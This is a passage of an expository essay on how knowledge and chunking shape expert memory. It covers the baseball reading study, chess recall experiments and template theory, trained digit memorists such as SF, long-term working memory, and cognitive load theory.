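In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie tested how far knowledge could make up for weak reading. Natalie Wexler explains in *Clearing Up Misconceptions About "the Baseball Study"* that they chose baseball because many children who read poorly know a lot about it. Recht and Leslie divided 64 junior high school students into four groups of 16, according to whether they read well or poorly and knew much or little about the game. The students silently read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it by moving figures, retold it in words, summarised it and sorted its sentences by importance.

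Recht and Leslie reported that students who knew baseball did better on every measure, and that the advantage was similar for good and poor readers. According to Shanahan on Literacy's *Prior Knowledge, Or He Isn't Going to Pick on the Baseball Study*, good readers who knew the game understood the passage no better than poor readers who knew it. Poor readers who knew baseball did better than good readers who did not.

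Relational complexity suggests why. Suppose a batter hits a long fly ball with one out and a runner on third base, and a fielder catches it. A newcomer has to relate the number of outs, the runner's position, the length of the hit and the catch to work out that the runner can probably score. A fan knows this whole situation as a sacrifice fly, and has working memory left to follow the rest of the inning. The fan can still unpack the chunk to work out that with two outs, the catch would have ended the inning with no run.

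Teachers and journalists often cite the study as proof that knowledge matters more than reading skill. *Some context on context* (2020) warns against relying on second-hand accounts of this small experiment. With 16 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference between good and poor readers. Recht and Leslie did not teach anyone baseball, so the fans may have differed from the other students in interest as well as knowledge. They also measured reading ability, not working memory, so the study cannot directly compare knowledge with working memory capacity.

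But other research supports the same conclusion. In 1987, Walker ran a similar study of adults that measured general aptitude instead of reading ability. Low-aptitude baseball experts recalled more of a passage than high-aptitude novices, and low- and high-aptitude experts recalled similar amounts of the important information. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, describes an experiment in which researchers read preschool children a book about birds. Children from richer families knew more about birds and understood the book better than children from poorer families. When the researchers read a story about invented animals, which no child could know about, the two groups did about equally well.

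The designs of the reading-span and baseball studies each favour the factor under study. A general reading test covers many topics, so knowing one subject well helps little and differences in working memory are easier to detect. Recht and Leslie used a single topic, baseball, and picked students who knew either a lot or a little about it. Neither design can establish fixed shares for capacity and knowledge, and the shares probably change with the text. Working memory should matter most where people cannot draw on what they know, as in the five-variable graphs. When the topic is familiar, knowledge determines how many separate variables the reader has to handle. It may also determine how much of the text the reader can keep available, if fans can use long-term memory almost as if it were working memory.

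## Comparing chess experts with novices, and simulating the difference

Chess allows cleaner comparisons between experts and novices than the baseball study did. Competitive players have numerical skill ratings, and an experimenter can make a position meaningless by shuffling its pieces around the board.

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how strong and weaker chess players choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps slightly fewer, and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on good moves while weaker players analysed bad ones. The striking difference was in memory. De Groot showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, took it away and asked them to rebuild it. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that a grandmaster put back 93% of the pieces after five seconds or less,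 while the weakest player, a good amateur, barely managed half.

### One master, one amateur and one beginner

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a beginner and a Class A player, a good amateur two grades below a master. Each looked for five seconds at positions with about 25 pieces, taken from the middle of real games. After one look, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. If a player made mistakes, the experimenters cleared the board and showed the position for another five seconds. The master needed three or four looks to get a whole board right, and the beginner once needed 14.

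When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master didn't simply have a better memory. He also lost most of his lead over the Class A player in endgames, where only 12 to 15 pieces are left, placing about eight correctly to the Class A player's seven. Endgames vary more than earlier positions, so they contain fewer familiar patterns.

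Chase and Simon's master placed far fewer pieces than De Groot's masters, who had placed 23 or 24 out of 25. He complained that some of the positions looked unreasonable, and that he couldn't get the sense of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon then tried nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, none of them in mid-exchange. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the Class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%.

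Chase and Simon also wanted to identify the individual chunks, so they gave the players a second task, copying a position that stayed in view on another board. The players could glance at it as often as necessary, and Chase and Simon assumed that they took in one chunk per glance. Video showed that players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance. The memory task involved no such glances, so Chase and Simon used a pause of more than two seconds to mark the boundary between chunks.

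To test this rule, they recorded whether, in each pair of pieces a player placed consecutively, one piece attacked or defended the other, and whether the two were adjacent or shared a colour or type. Pieces placed in quick succession usually had several of these relations. Pieces on either side of a long pause were related about as often as pieces picked at random. The relations between pieces placed within one glance in the copying task were very similar to those between pieces placed a short pause apart in the memory task, with a correlation of .89.

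By this measure, the master's chunks were slightly larger than the others', averaging 2.5 pieces against 2.1 for the Class A player and 1.9 for the beginner. His first chunk on a middle-game board averaged 3.8. Most of his chunks were ordinary. Of the 77 that Chase and Simon examined, over three quarters fell into three types: pawn chains, the usual shelter around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. Pawn chains appeared in 47 of the 77.

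Chase and Simon predicted that all players would recall about the same number of chunks, as they should if everyone has the same working memory. But on middle-game boards the master recalled 7.7 chunks, the Class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. Chase and Simon thought that the master might organise chunks into larger groups, or might work out where some of the pieces ought to stand. Such guesses can be quite good, since De Groot had found that a person can get over 44% of the pieces right by ignoring the board and setting out a typical master position.

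Other researchers soon found that experts recall meaningful material from their own field better than novices in go, bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball.

### What remains when the pieces are shuffled

An expert's advantage almost disappears on random material, though psychology textbooks took from Chase and Simon the lesson that it disappears entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed about a dozen experiments with shuffled positions and found that strong players generally kept a small lead. After seeing a position for five seconds, masters placed an average of 5.5 pieces correctly and the weakest players 2.6. Most of the experiments had too few players for a difference of that size to reach statistical significance.

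Experts also recall scrambled material better than novices in fields other than chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected 55 experiments that tested this, using material such as computer programs with their lines out of order or musical notes in random positions. Experts did better in 49 of them. The average correlation between skill and recall was .41 across the 28 groups (903 people) for which Sala and Gobet could calculate it. Squaring that suggests skill accounts for about 17% of the differences in recall between people. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to .29, which reduces skill's share of the differences to about 8%.

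The correlation was highest in music, at .69, possibly because some of the music was not very random. In one series of experiments, people recalled only five notes, each in one of nine positions on the stave, so familiar patterns must have turned up often. The correlation was .30 in sport and .24 in a mixed group that included taxi drivers and chemists, but with only three samples each, neither figure differed reliably from zero.

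Sala and Gobet's explanation is that some familiar patterns survive shuffling by luck, and a person who knows more patterns is more likely to notice one. For example, a shuffled board may have two pawns side by side in front of a rook. An expert who remembered only the overall character of a position ("an attack on the king's side") would have nothing to remember, since a shuffled board has no overall character. This is good evidence that small chunks are part of expert memory, but it doesn't show that they are all of it.

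### Where the first theory failed

Chase and Simon proposed that a master holds about seven chunks in short-term memory, so a new task should displace them. Neil Charness tested this by giving players another task during a 30-second gap between seeing a position and rebuilding it. They lost only 6 to 8% of what they would otherwise have recalled. Even finding the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce recall.

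Players can also remember several boards at once. Gobet and Simon showed them up to five positions, one after another, for five seconds each. Another team went up to nine, for eight seconds each. Most players could recall four or five boards with about 60% accuracy. At that accuracy, four boards of 25 pieces come to 60 recalled pieces, which would take 24 places in memory if each chunk held 2.5 pieces. Gobet and Simon also trained one player in a memory technique that uses the names of famous players. He recalled up to nine positions and placed as many as 160 pieces correctly.

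Chase and Simon may have underestimated the size of chunks in their 1973 experiment. They tested only one master, who was in his forties and out of practice. Their players also had to pick up real pieces, and a hand holds only four or five. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) repeated the experiment with a larger group, who placed pieces on a computer screen with a mouse. They found the same two-second boundary between chunks, but the masters' largest chunks reached nearly 17 pieces.

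The new figure might have come from using a computer or from testing different players. Gobet and Clarkson's *Chunks in expert memory* therefore tested four masters, four Class B players and four novices on both a real board and a screen. The players were equally accurate with both methods, but their chunks were very different.

| Players | Pieces recalled, real positions | Pieces recalled, shuffled positions | Largest chunk on screen, real positions |
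|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 70% | 22% | 14.8 pieces |
| Class B players | 45% | 17% | 9.0 pieces |
| Novices | 17% | 14% | 6.3 pieces |

On the screen, players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks per position. On the real board, the masters' largest chunk shrank to 7.5 pieces and their number of chunks rose to 4.5. Gobet and Clarkson infer that a player who stops to pick up another handful of pieces splits one chunk into two.

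The figure of about three chunks depends partly on how they counted. They ignored any piece that a player placed on its own, because players usually got these wrong, but they included wrongly placed pieces in chunks. The novices' largest chunk averaged 6.3 pieces, although they got only about four pieces right on the whole board, so some of their supposed chunks must have been quick guesses. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, used a similar rule and a computer, and counted 3.8 chunks for masters and 4.1 for the next grade down. Some large chunks may also be several smaller ones that a player strings together while placing the pieces. The safest reading is that players at every level hold between two and five chunks, close to Cowan's limit or below it, and that masters do better mainly because their chunks are larger.

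### Template theory and the CHREST program

A pattern of 15 pieces will rarely recur in exactly the same form, so a master who relied on such large chunks would need a vast number of them. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that a player can fill quickly. The core holds about a dozen pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a given kind of position. Each slot holds a detail that varies, such as the location of the queen's knight.

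Suppose a template has four slots, each with five common fillings. It then covers 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 versions of the position. Without slots, a player would have to learn 625 separate large chunks.

CHREST is a computer program that implements this theory. It stores patterns in a network of tests, much like a botanist's key for identifying plants. For a common arrangement around the white king, the path through the network might test in turn for pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a king on g1 and a knight on f3. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) The node at the end of the path holds the pattern. In the chunking theory each test takes about 10 milliseconds, so these five take about 50 milliseconds.

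The program learns from thousands of positions taken from grandmaster games. In one version it picks 20 squares on each board, collects the pieces within two squares of each, and runs them through the network. When it meets a pattern that the network doesn't contain, it adds a node. According to the theory, a person takes about eight seconds to add a node and about one second to add a detail to an existing one. When enough branches below a node test for the same feature, such as a square or a type of piece, the program turns that feature into a slot.

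In a recall test, the program again looks at 20 squares, about as many as a person looks at in five seconds. Each time it finds a matching node in the network, it puts a pointer to that node into a short-term memory with three places. If the node is a template, the program can also fill its slots, in less than a second each. When the board disappears, the program follows the pointers and puts down the pieces stored in those nodes.

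According to the theory, a master notices a few chunks that together suggest a familiar type of position, such as the Panov-Botvinnik Attack, which arises from a well-known opening. The template for that position supplies about twelve pieces at once, and the master corrects any that are on unusual squares. The template's slots hold another three or four chunks. If each chunk has three pieces, the master can hold 21 to 24 of the 25 pieces in one place in working memory. The template also includes typical plans and moves.

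Templates explain the results that the first theory couldn't. Someone who remembers four or five boards needs one template for each. Details in the slots are already in long-term memory, so another task doesn't push them out. In 2000 Gobet and Simon compared the program with people who had seen game positions and random positions for between one second and one minute. Their paper, *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, reports a close match and attributes the masters' high scores after brief viewing to templates.

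Ericsson and Kintsch explain expert recall differently, by a skill they call long-term working memory. Gobet argues that if their theory is read literally, masters store each piece on a mental chessboard and should recall shuffled positions far better than they do. His argument does not rule out looser readings of the theory. Gobet also helped to design template theory and co-wrote nearly all of the tests that favour it.

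### How many chunks a master knows

The best-known estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. It comes from MAPP, a program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote in 1973. MAPP learned patterns and then recalled positions, and it did better than a Class A player but worse than a master. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to match the strongest players. A competent English speaker knows a similar number of words.

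This method can't give a precise answer. In CHREST, recall rises with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so every doubling of the network adds the same number of percentage points. If human recall grows the same way, an error of a few points in measuring a master's recall could easily double or halve the estimated number of chunks.

Dennis Holding, a psychologist who doubted chunking theory, thought that 2,500 chunks might be enough. A king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 is in much the same situation as a king on b1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2. If players store the pattern without its location, one chunk covers both. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right keeps every relation between the pieces but puts familiar groups on unfamiliar squares. If Holding was right, players should recall the mirrored positions as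 well as the originals.

Players recalled chess positions less well when left and right were swapped. Masters recalled 77% of the pieces in the usual arrangement and 63% in the swapped one. The average loss across all players was about 10 percentage points, and a version of the CHREST computer model that stored the exact location of every pattern lost about 11 points. Swapping the White and Black sides made no reliable difference to the players' recall. Pertti Saariluoma had already found that players recall a quarter of the board badly if it has changed places with another quarter.

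These experiments are evidence against Holding's reason for a low number, but they don't measure the number of chunks. Gobet and Simon accept that masters also have some general patterns, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Later estimates are higher. Reingold and Sheridan cite a figure of about 300,000, which they attribute to Gobet and Simon's 2000 work.

If a new chunk takes eight seconds to learn, anyone can work out how long each of these collections would take to build.

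| Chunks | Where the number comes from | Learning time at 8 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Holding's suggestion | about 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Low end of Simon and Gilmartin's range | 22 hours |
| 50,000 | The usual estimate | 111 hours |
| 100,000 | High end of Simon and Gilmartin's range | 222 hours |
| 300,000 | The later estimate | 667 hours |

*It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) cites Simon and Chase's estimate that reaching master strength takes 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice. At eight seconds per chunk, learning 50,000 chunks would take about 1% of the lower figure, and even 300,000 would take less than 7%. Either eight seconds is far too short to learn a chunk that has to last for years, or masters spend most of their practice time learning something other than chunks.

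Both are plausible. The theory's eight seconds cover adding one pattern to the network but not remembering it a year later, and a player may have to see a pattern many times. If each chunk actually took ten times as long, 50,000 chunks would take about 1,100 hours, which would still leave most of the practice time unexplained.

Templates could explain much more of the training time. Gobet and Simon guess that each takes "perhaps of the order of hours" to learn, and that masters have several thousand. At two hours each, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours. Players also have to learn which move or plan goes with each pattern, and they spend much of their time thinking about particular games without learning anything general. These figures are rough guesses, and nobody has measured how long one template takes to learn. But if they are anywhere near right, a person could store the basic patterns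 of a field fairly quickly and still need years to organise and use them. Someone trying to follow arguments in an unfamiliar subject would face the same problem, and a list of its basic units would be only a small part of what they needed.

### The constraint account

Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang objected in 1998 that this line of research should have studied the material first, and only then asked how the mind deals with it. Real chess positions are constrained by the rules, since a pawn can never stand on its own side's first row, and by the players' goals, such as keeping the king safe. In their constraint attunement hypothesis, Vicente and Wang proposed that experts become attuned to the constraints that matter for the goals of their field, and that their advantage in recall depends on how much of this order the material contains. The hypothesis predicts how well experts will do but doesn't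 explain the mental processes behind their recall.

In one of Saariluoma's experiments, masters recalled positions better when the games had more order. He read out the moves of a game, at two seconds for each piece moved, and asked players to say where all the pieces were without seeing a board. Some games were real, some consisted of random but legal moves, and some consisted of random moves that could break the rules. After 15 moves, masters knew the locations of nearly all the pieces in the first two kinds of game and less than 20% in the third. After 25 moves, they still knew close to 90% in real games but only 60% in the random legal ones.

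Gobet explains the same result with chunks. Every game begins from the same familiar position, and random legal moves lead away from it only slowly, so for quite a while masters still find patterns they know. Illegal moves break up those patterns much sooner. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

When researchers shuffle a real chess position, they usually keep the same set of pieces, so some order remains. Vicente and Wang could say that masters' small lead on shuffled boards comes from this leftover order. Completely random positions can test that explanation. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters randomised both the squares and the selection of pieces, and briefly showed the results to 36 players of widely different strength. If the lead depended on leftover order, it should have disappeared, but the stronger players still did better,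 because someone who knows a huge number of patterns will find a few even in random positions.

That is a good reply to the strong version of the constraint account, but it doesn't address Vicente and Wang's other complaint, that recall is a contrived task in a field like chess. Playing chess doesn't involve memorising positions and reconstructing them on an empty board. Strong players can do this as a side effect of something else they have learned.

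### What recall says about understanding

De Groot thought Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood more about a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Recall tests can't confirm that, because a person could remember where all the pieces are without knowing who is winning.

Saariluoma built chess positions by combining four quarters of the board, each taken from a different real game and kept in its original place. The resulting positions made no sense as a whole, and some could not have occurred in a legal game, but players still recalled them about as well as real positions. Familiar parts were nearly enough for rebuilding the board, so a high recall score is weak evidence that someone has understood the whole position.

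An expert can recognise a whole position without recalling its pieces much better. The master in Chase and Simon's study recognised four of the nine puzzle positions within a second. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those positions and 79% of those in the others.

Some results do suggest that masters see more than arrangements of pieces. Chase and Simon looked for the strongest attacks in 14 of their master's positions. In 11 of the 18 attacks they found, the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk. These pieces were often far apart but shared a target, usually the enemy king. In an experiment by Hans Gruber, players had to work out a hidden position by asking questions. Weak players asked where single pieces stood, while experts asked about plans and how the game had gone so far.

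Choosing a move also depends on working memory, but in a different way from recall. Trevor Robbins and colleagues gave players a second task to do while looking at a position. A verbal task did very little harm. A task that used visual and spatial memory, or one that tied up general attention, cut recall by more than two thirds but performance on chess problems by only about a third. Gobet and Simon acknowledge that players may use very specific patterns to find quite general knowledge, such as the idea of advancing the pawns, and that only tasks other than recall could test this.

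## People who trained their memory for years

Chess masters spend years building their chunks before a psychologist tests them, so it is hard to say how much of their skill comes from practice and how much from the memory they started with. In the late 1970s William Chase, who had run the chess experiments with Simon, and K. Anders Ericsson avoided this problem by watching an ordinary person develop a memory skill from the start. Martin and Fernberger had reported in 1929 that two students raised their digit spans to 14 in about 50 hours of practice, but Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that the pair gave no details of how the students did it.

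The new subject was Steve Faloon, an undergraduate whom the papers call SF. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, describe his memory and intelligence as average for a college student. They read him random digits, one a second, for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. They made the next list one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. After each list, SF explained what he had been thinking. His span rose from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980).

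For four days SF mostly repeated the digits to himself, as most people do. On the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped, and he mentioned a trick for the first time. He was a very good long-distance runner and had started to hear groups of digits as running times.

### How SF remembered a list

Suppose the experimenter reads out 3 4 9 2 1 9 4 6 8 9 3 7 0 2 5. SF has already decided to split a list of this length into groups of four, four, three and four. He codes the first group as 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile, and the second as 1946, the year after the Second World War ended. He makes the third the age of a very old man, 89.3, because 8:93 isn't a possible running time. He repeats the last four digits to himself until he has to answer. SF used all three of these codes, two of which are from *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*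 (Chase and Ericsson, 1979).

When SF recalled the list, he thought of the first position in his plan, which brought back the near-record mile. Many running times are near the record, so that description alone would not give him exactly 3492. Chase and Ericsson suggest that he stored a more specific description, such as "just under 3:50", and stored the size of the decimal separately. If he had already heard a similar time that day, he noted how the two differed, for example that one was a tenth of a second faster.

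To test whether coding digits as running times helped SF, Chase and Ericsson gave him lists that he could not easily code that way. His average span fell from about 16 digits to under 13. It would probably have fallen further if he had not found workarounds, such as treating 564 as 5 minutes 64 seconds and storing it as a mile in 6:04. When they gave him lists made up entirely of running times, his span rose from about 15 digits to 19.5.

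But codes alone can't explain a span of 79. If each code covers four digits, a person with room for seven codes can hold only 28 digits, and a person with room for four can hold only 16. SF did get stuck at about 18 digits, when he began to confuse the order of his running times. He got past this by putting the four-digit groups in one set and the three-digit groups in another. He got stuck again when each set had more than four groups, and improved once he divided the sets into smaller ones. By the time he could recall 80 digits, he was using about 22 groups arranged in at least three levels.

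Chase and Ericsson call this plan a retrieval structure, a well-practised set of cues that lets a person store new material in long-term memory and find it again at once. The method of loci, which Greek and Roman orators used, works the same way. The speaker pictures each item at a landmark along a familiar route, and later recalls the items by imagining walking the route. SF's landmarks were positions in his plan, such as "second group in the first set of fours". He had to keep only his current position in working memory, which took at most four features to specify, instead of all 22 codes.

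Other details suggest that he did use this plan. His voice fell at the end of each set. When Chase and Ericsson gave him one group and asked for the one before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds if both were in the same set and 10.1 seconds if they were not. Some of his mistakes were groups from the same position in the previous list.

Chase and Ericsson also trained two other people for long periods. One made up her own codes from dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 in the afternoon, but she had no plan for grouping the digits. She kept pace with SF up to about 18 digits, then stopped improving and eventually gave up. The other was a long-distance runner whom they taught to use SF's system, and after 75 hours he was slightly ahead of where SF had been at that stage. Because only one person used each method, differences in talent or motivation could explain the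 result, but 18 digits is about the limit to expect for someone with good codes and no plan for grouping digits.

### Whether SF's working memory grew

After three months of practice with digits, Chase and Ericsson tested SF on consonants. His span was about six, which is normal for an untrained person. If practice had enlarged his working memory, he should have remembered more letters too. His habits with digits also stayed within ordinary limits. He never made a code longer than five digits and never silently repeated more than six. He had trouble early on with sets of five groups, and after that he kept to four or fewer.

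In another experiment, SF had to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds after hearing a list. He forgot little except the last group, which he had been repeating to himself, so the rest of the list was no longer in working memory. But when a second experimenter read out a letter after each group and SF had to repeat it at once, his span fell from about 32 digits to about 20. SF was usually still working on one group while he heard the next, and repeating the letters took up time and working memory he needed for this. He therefore still needed working memory to put a list into long-term memory, though he could keep it there without effort.

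SF's codes and plan were nearly complete after 100 hours, but he kept improving for at least another 150 because he got faster at using them. In an early test at three digits a second, he could not form codes at all, and his span fell back to eight or nine digits.

*Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores* goes further, arguing that SF's results should have refuted the idea of a small, fixed store, and that Chase and Ericsson preserved it by adding retrieval structures. The best reply is that SF's span fell back to an ordinary length as soon as he was tested on consonants instead of digits. A psychologist who rejects the store could answer that SF knew nothing useful about strings of consonants. Either way, his gains depended on knowledge that applied only to digits. *Can short-term memory be trained?* likewise attributes such gains to strategies that use long-term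 memory, and finds little evidence that extensive practice changes the underlying capacity.

### Other trained memorists

The second runner, Dario Donatelli, known as DD, reached a longer span than SF. He practised for around 800 hours and raised his span from 8 digits to 104. Researchers tested him again after about 30 years with almost no practice. On the first day his span was 10, so he could use almost none of his skill, but his span reached 19 over the next three days. SF had needed about 30 sessions to reach 18, so Donatelli had probably kept part of the skill.

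Other memorists have reached longer spans on the same kind of task. Feng Wang won the World Memory Championship by recalling 300 digits heard at one per second, and *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist* reports that he recalled 200 in the laboratory. Earlier trainees needed more time for each group of digits as the lists got longer, which seemed to set a limit, but that limit did not appear to apply to Feng Wang.

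Even among people who memorise digits, the skill can be very narrow. Chao Lu spent thousands of hours learning the decimals of pi, but *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits* (2009) reports that his span was in the normal range when researchers read him digits at a fixed rate. This was presumably because he had always worked at his own speed. A memorist can sometimes extend a skill by recoding new material as the kind they already memorise. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise Research* (Delaney, 2018) describes how Rajan Mahadevan, who had a very long digit span, learned to recode symbols such as @ and # as digits. After eight sessions he could recall 26 symbols.

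SF started with an average memory and within two years matched people famous for theirs, but his case doesn't show how many others could do the same. He already knew a great deal about running, and he kept training for two years. Another student who started the same training never found a code and quit after a couple of weeks. Both people who passed 80 digits in this research were runners, so it is unclear how well the method would suit someone without a rich stock of numbers in long-term memory.

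Martin Dresler, Boris Konrad and their colleagues tested more people, using lists of words. *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say* (Goldman, 2017) reports that 17 leading memory athletes recalled nearly 71 of 72 words 20 minutes after studying them, while untrained people recalled about 40. The researchers then divided 51 other untrained people into three groups. One practised the method of loci online every day for six weeks, one did working-memory exercises and one did nothing. The first group ended up recalling almost as many words as the athletes, and did about as well with a new list four months later. The other two groups made no such gains. The athletes' scores were almost perfect, so a list of 72 words was too short to show how much better they were than the trainees.

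The researchers also scanned people's brains at rest to measure how closely activity in 71 regions rose and fell together. After training, the patterns in the first group looked more like those of the athletes, and the people whose patterns had changed most in this direction improved most. The scans show that the effect of training lasted beyond the exercises, but not that anyone's working memory had grown. According to one of the researchers, the athletes say their skill does not carry over to daily life and that they lose their car keys as often as anyone else.

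One comparison is harder to fit with this picture. Association for Psychological Science's *Extreme Memory* describes a test in which memory athletes recalled about 70 of 100 words, while 15 students recalled about 10. The athletes also did much better when they had to judge whether sums such as 5 + 4 = 9 were correct while remembering the middle digit of each. Psychologists think such tasks depend on control of attention as much as on memory. The athletes may have applied their techniques to this task too, or people with unusually good attention may be more likely to take up memory sports. Only a study that follows people from the start of their training, as Chase and Ericsson's did, can distinguish these explanations.

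### Long-term working memory

SF could use long-term memory during a task because his codes linked new digits to things he already knew well. Until the 1980s, psychologists generally thought long-term memory was too slow and unreliable for this. Delaney cites a textbook that described people forgetting half of a list of paired items within 48 seconds, but the pairs in such experiments were usually unrelated. In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued that experts in many fields do something similar to SF. According to their theory of long-term working memory, which does not propose a new kind of memory, experts learn to store the results of each step of their thinking in long-term memory and need to keep only a few cues in working memory to retrieve them.

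Experts can do this by attaching new material to a retrieval structure that they prepared in advance, as SF did, or by linking it to what they already know and to other parts of the same material, which Ericsson and Kintsch call elaboration. A person reading a detective novel might link a muddy boot in chapter nine to the gardener and to the rain in chapter two. Each link gives the reader another way to recall the boot. Ericsson and Kintsch applied the theory to waiters' memory for orders, mental arithmetic, medical diagnosis, chess and reading.

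Ericsson and Kintsch's evidence on reading came mostly from experiments in which Murray Glanzer and his colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence after each sentence of a text. Readers understood the text as well as they did without the interruptions, and took only about 0.4 seconds longer over each sentence. If they had kept the thread of the text in working memory, the interruptions should have wiped it out. Ericsson and Kintsch argued that the thread was in long-term memory and that readers needed just a moment to retrieve it.

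Interruptions slowed people more when they were reading difficult texts on unfamiliar subjects. An unrelated sentence inserted mid-sentence slowed them by about 1.3 seconds, and a piece of arithmetic by about 1.8. These interruptions came at a worse moment than Glanzer's, so the comparison is not exact, but the theory predicts a difference of this kind, because readers who know little about a subject have little knowledge to connect the text to. More recent work has found that longer and more demanding interruptions do harm comprehension, at least among people with low working-memory spans. Delaney accepts this, but points out that the surprising result was always how much readers remembered after an interruption.

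### Gobet's objections

Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, argues that the theory is too vague to test. Ericsson and Kintsch do not define the patterns and schemas it depends on, or say how long an expert takes to store a cue. They also use "retrieval structure" for different things. SF's plan took months to learn and stayed much the same from one list to the next, but a reader builds the structure of a text within seconds and never uses it again.

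His most specific objection concerns time. In the other fields Ericsson and Kintsch discuss, experts have at least a second for each item, but a chess master who sees 25 pieces for five seconds has a fifth of a second for each. If masters attached every piece to a square on a mental board, they would have to work several times faster than SF. They also recall no more than about 70% of the pieces on shuffled boards even after a full minute, which is too few for this to be their method. If masters instead attach whole familiar patterns to the mental board, the theory fits the results, but then the patterns explain the recall, and a working memory with a few ordinary places would be enough.

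Ericsson and Kintsch replied to Gobet in the same journal with *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots* (2000), a title that turns his criticism back on him. Delaney explains the disagreement as one about slots, which templates have and Ericsson and Kintsch's retrieval structures do not. In their theory, a retrieval structure is a set of cues that a person deliberately links to new material while studying it and recreates at recall. A cue may lead to the right digits only in combination with others, such as how recent the memory is. This answers the idea of a mental board with a slot for each square. It leaves open how quickly a master can form such links, and Delaney agrees with Gobet that the theory's predictions are often unclear and that it needs a working computer model.

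Gobet accepts that most experts can store material in long-term memory quickly, but thinks that all-purpose plans like SF's exist only in people who set out to improve their memories. This seems right on present evidence. Detailed experiments support the existence of such plans in memorists, but nobody has produced comparable evidence for readers or chess players, who may rely on schemas and templates that they picked up without trying to train their memory.

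A person can learn to store material without learning to think with it. Delaney describes a study in which Ericsson and Harris taught a woman who had never played chess to memorise positions. After 50 hours she could put the pieces back in place, but what she remembered didn't help her play. To choose a move, players have to store a position in a form that lets them work out what would happen if a piece moved, and learning to do that takes far longer.

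## Teaching experiments and cognitive load theory

The woman who spent 50 hours memorising chess positions still couldn't play well, so what people learn depends greatly on what they practise. Researchers can study this by teaching similar groups the same material in different ways and comparing their test scores. Much of this research tests cognitive load theory, which the Australian psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. Its central claim is that students learn little from a lesson that demands more working memory than they have, even if every sentence is clear.

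### Intrinsic and extraneous load

Intrinsic load is the demand that the material itself makes on working memory, given what the learner already knows. Extraneous load is the extra demand that comes from its presentation. A student who must look back and forth between a geometry diagram and a paragraph about its angles carries extraneous load, because the teacher could have written the steps on the diagram. The two loads add up, so clumsy presentation does little harm when the material is easy. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, treat intrinsic load as constant for a given learner and material, so a teacher can reduce it only by changing what there is to learn or by adding to what the learner knows.

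In 1998, Sweller and his colleagues published a version of the theory that also included germane load, the effort of building schemas. This made the theory hard to refute, because researchers could call a heavy load extraneous if students did badly and germane if they did well. The theory also counted the same work twice, since building a schema for an equation involves working on its elements, which intrinsic load already covers. Sweller and his colleagues now use "germane" for the working memory that a learner devotes to intrinsic load, and no longer add it to the total load.

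### Counting the elements of one equation

Element interactivity is the number of elements a learner must consider together because none makes sense alone. A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about the symbol for chlorine. Learning all the chemical symbols is hard because there are so many, but each one takes up little working memory. In an equation, every symbol affects what the student may do with the others, so the student must consider them together.

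Chen and colleagues count the elements for a novice who has to solve a/b = c for a. The solution has three lines: a/b = c, then ab/b = cb, then a = cb.

| What the novice has to take in | Elements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The symbols in a/b = c | 5 | 5 |
| The goal, "solve for a" | 1 | 6 |
| Multiplying the left side by b, to remove the denominator, gives ab/b | 4 | 10 |
| The two sides must stay equal, so the right side needs the same treatment | 3 | 13 |
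| The symbols in ab/b = cb | 7 | 20 |
| On the left, the b on top cancels the b underneath and leaves a by itself | 7 | 27 |
| a = cb is the answer | 1 | 28 |

A person who knows the solution schema sees a/b = c and retrieves a = cb as a single unit, so working memory has to hold only one element.

Nobody can hold 28 separate things in mind, yet most pupils eventually learn to solve this equation. According to Chen and colleagues, novices do this by attending to a few elements at a time. With the hardest material, they may first have to learn the parts by rote and work out later how the parts combine. Relational complexity would give a much smaller number than 28, since it includes only the variables that a person relates in a single step.

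### Worked examples

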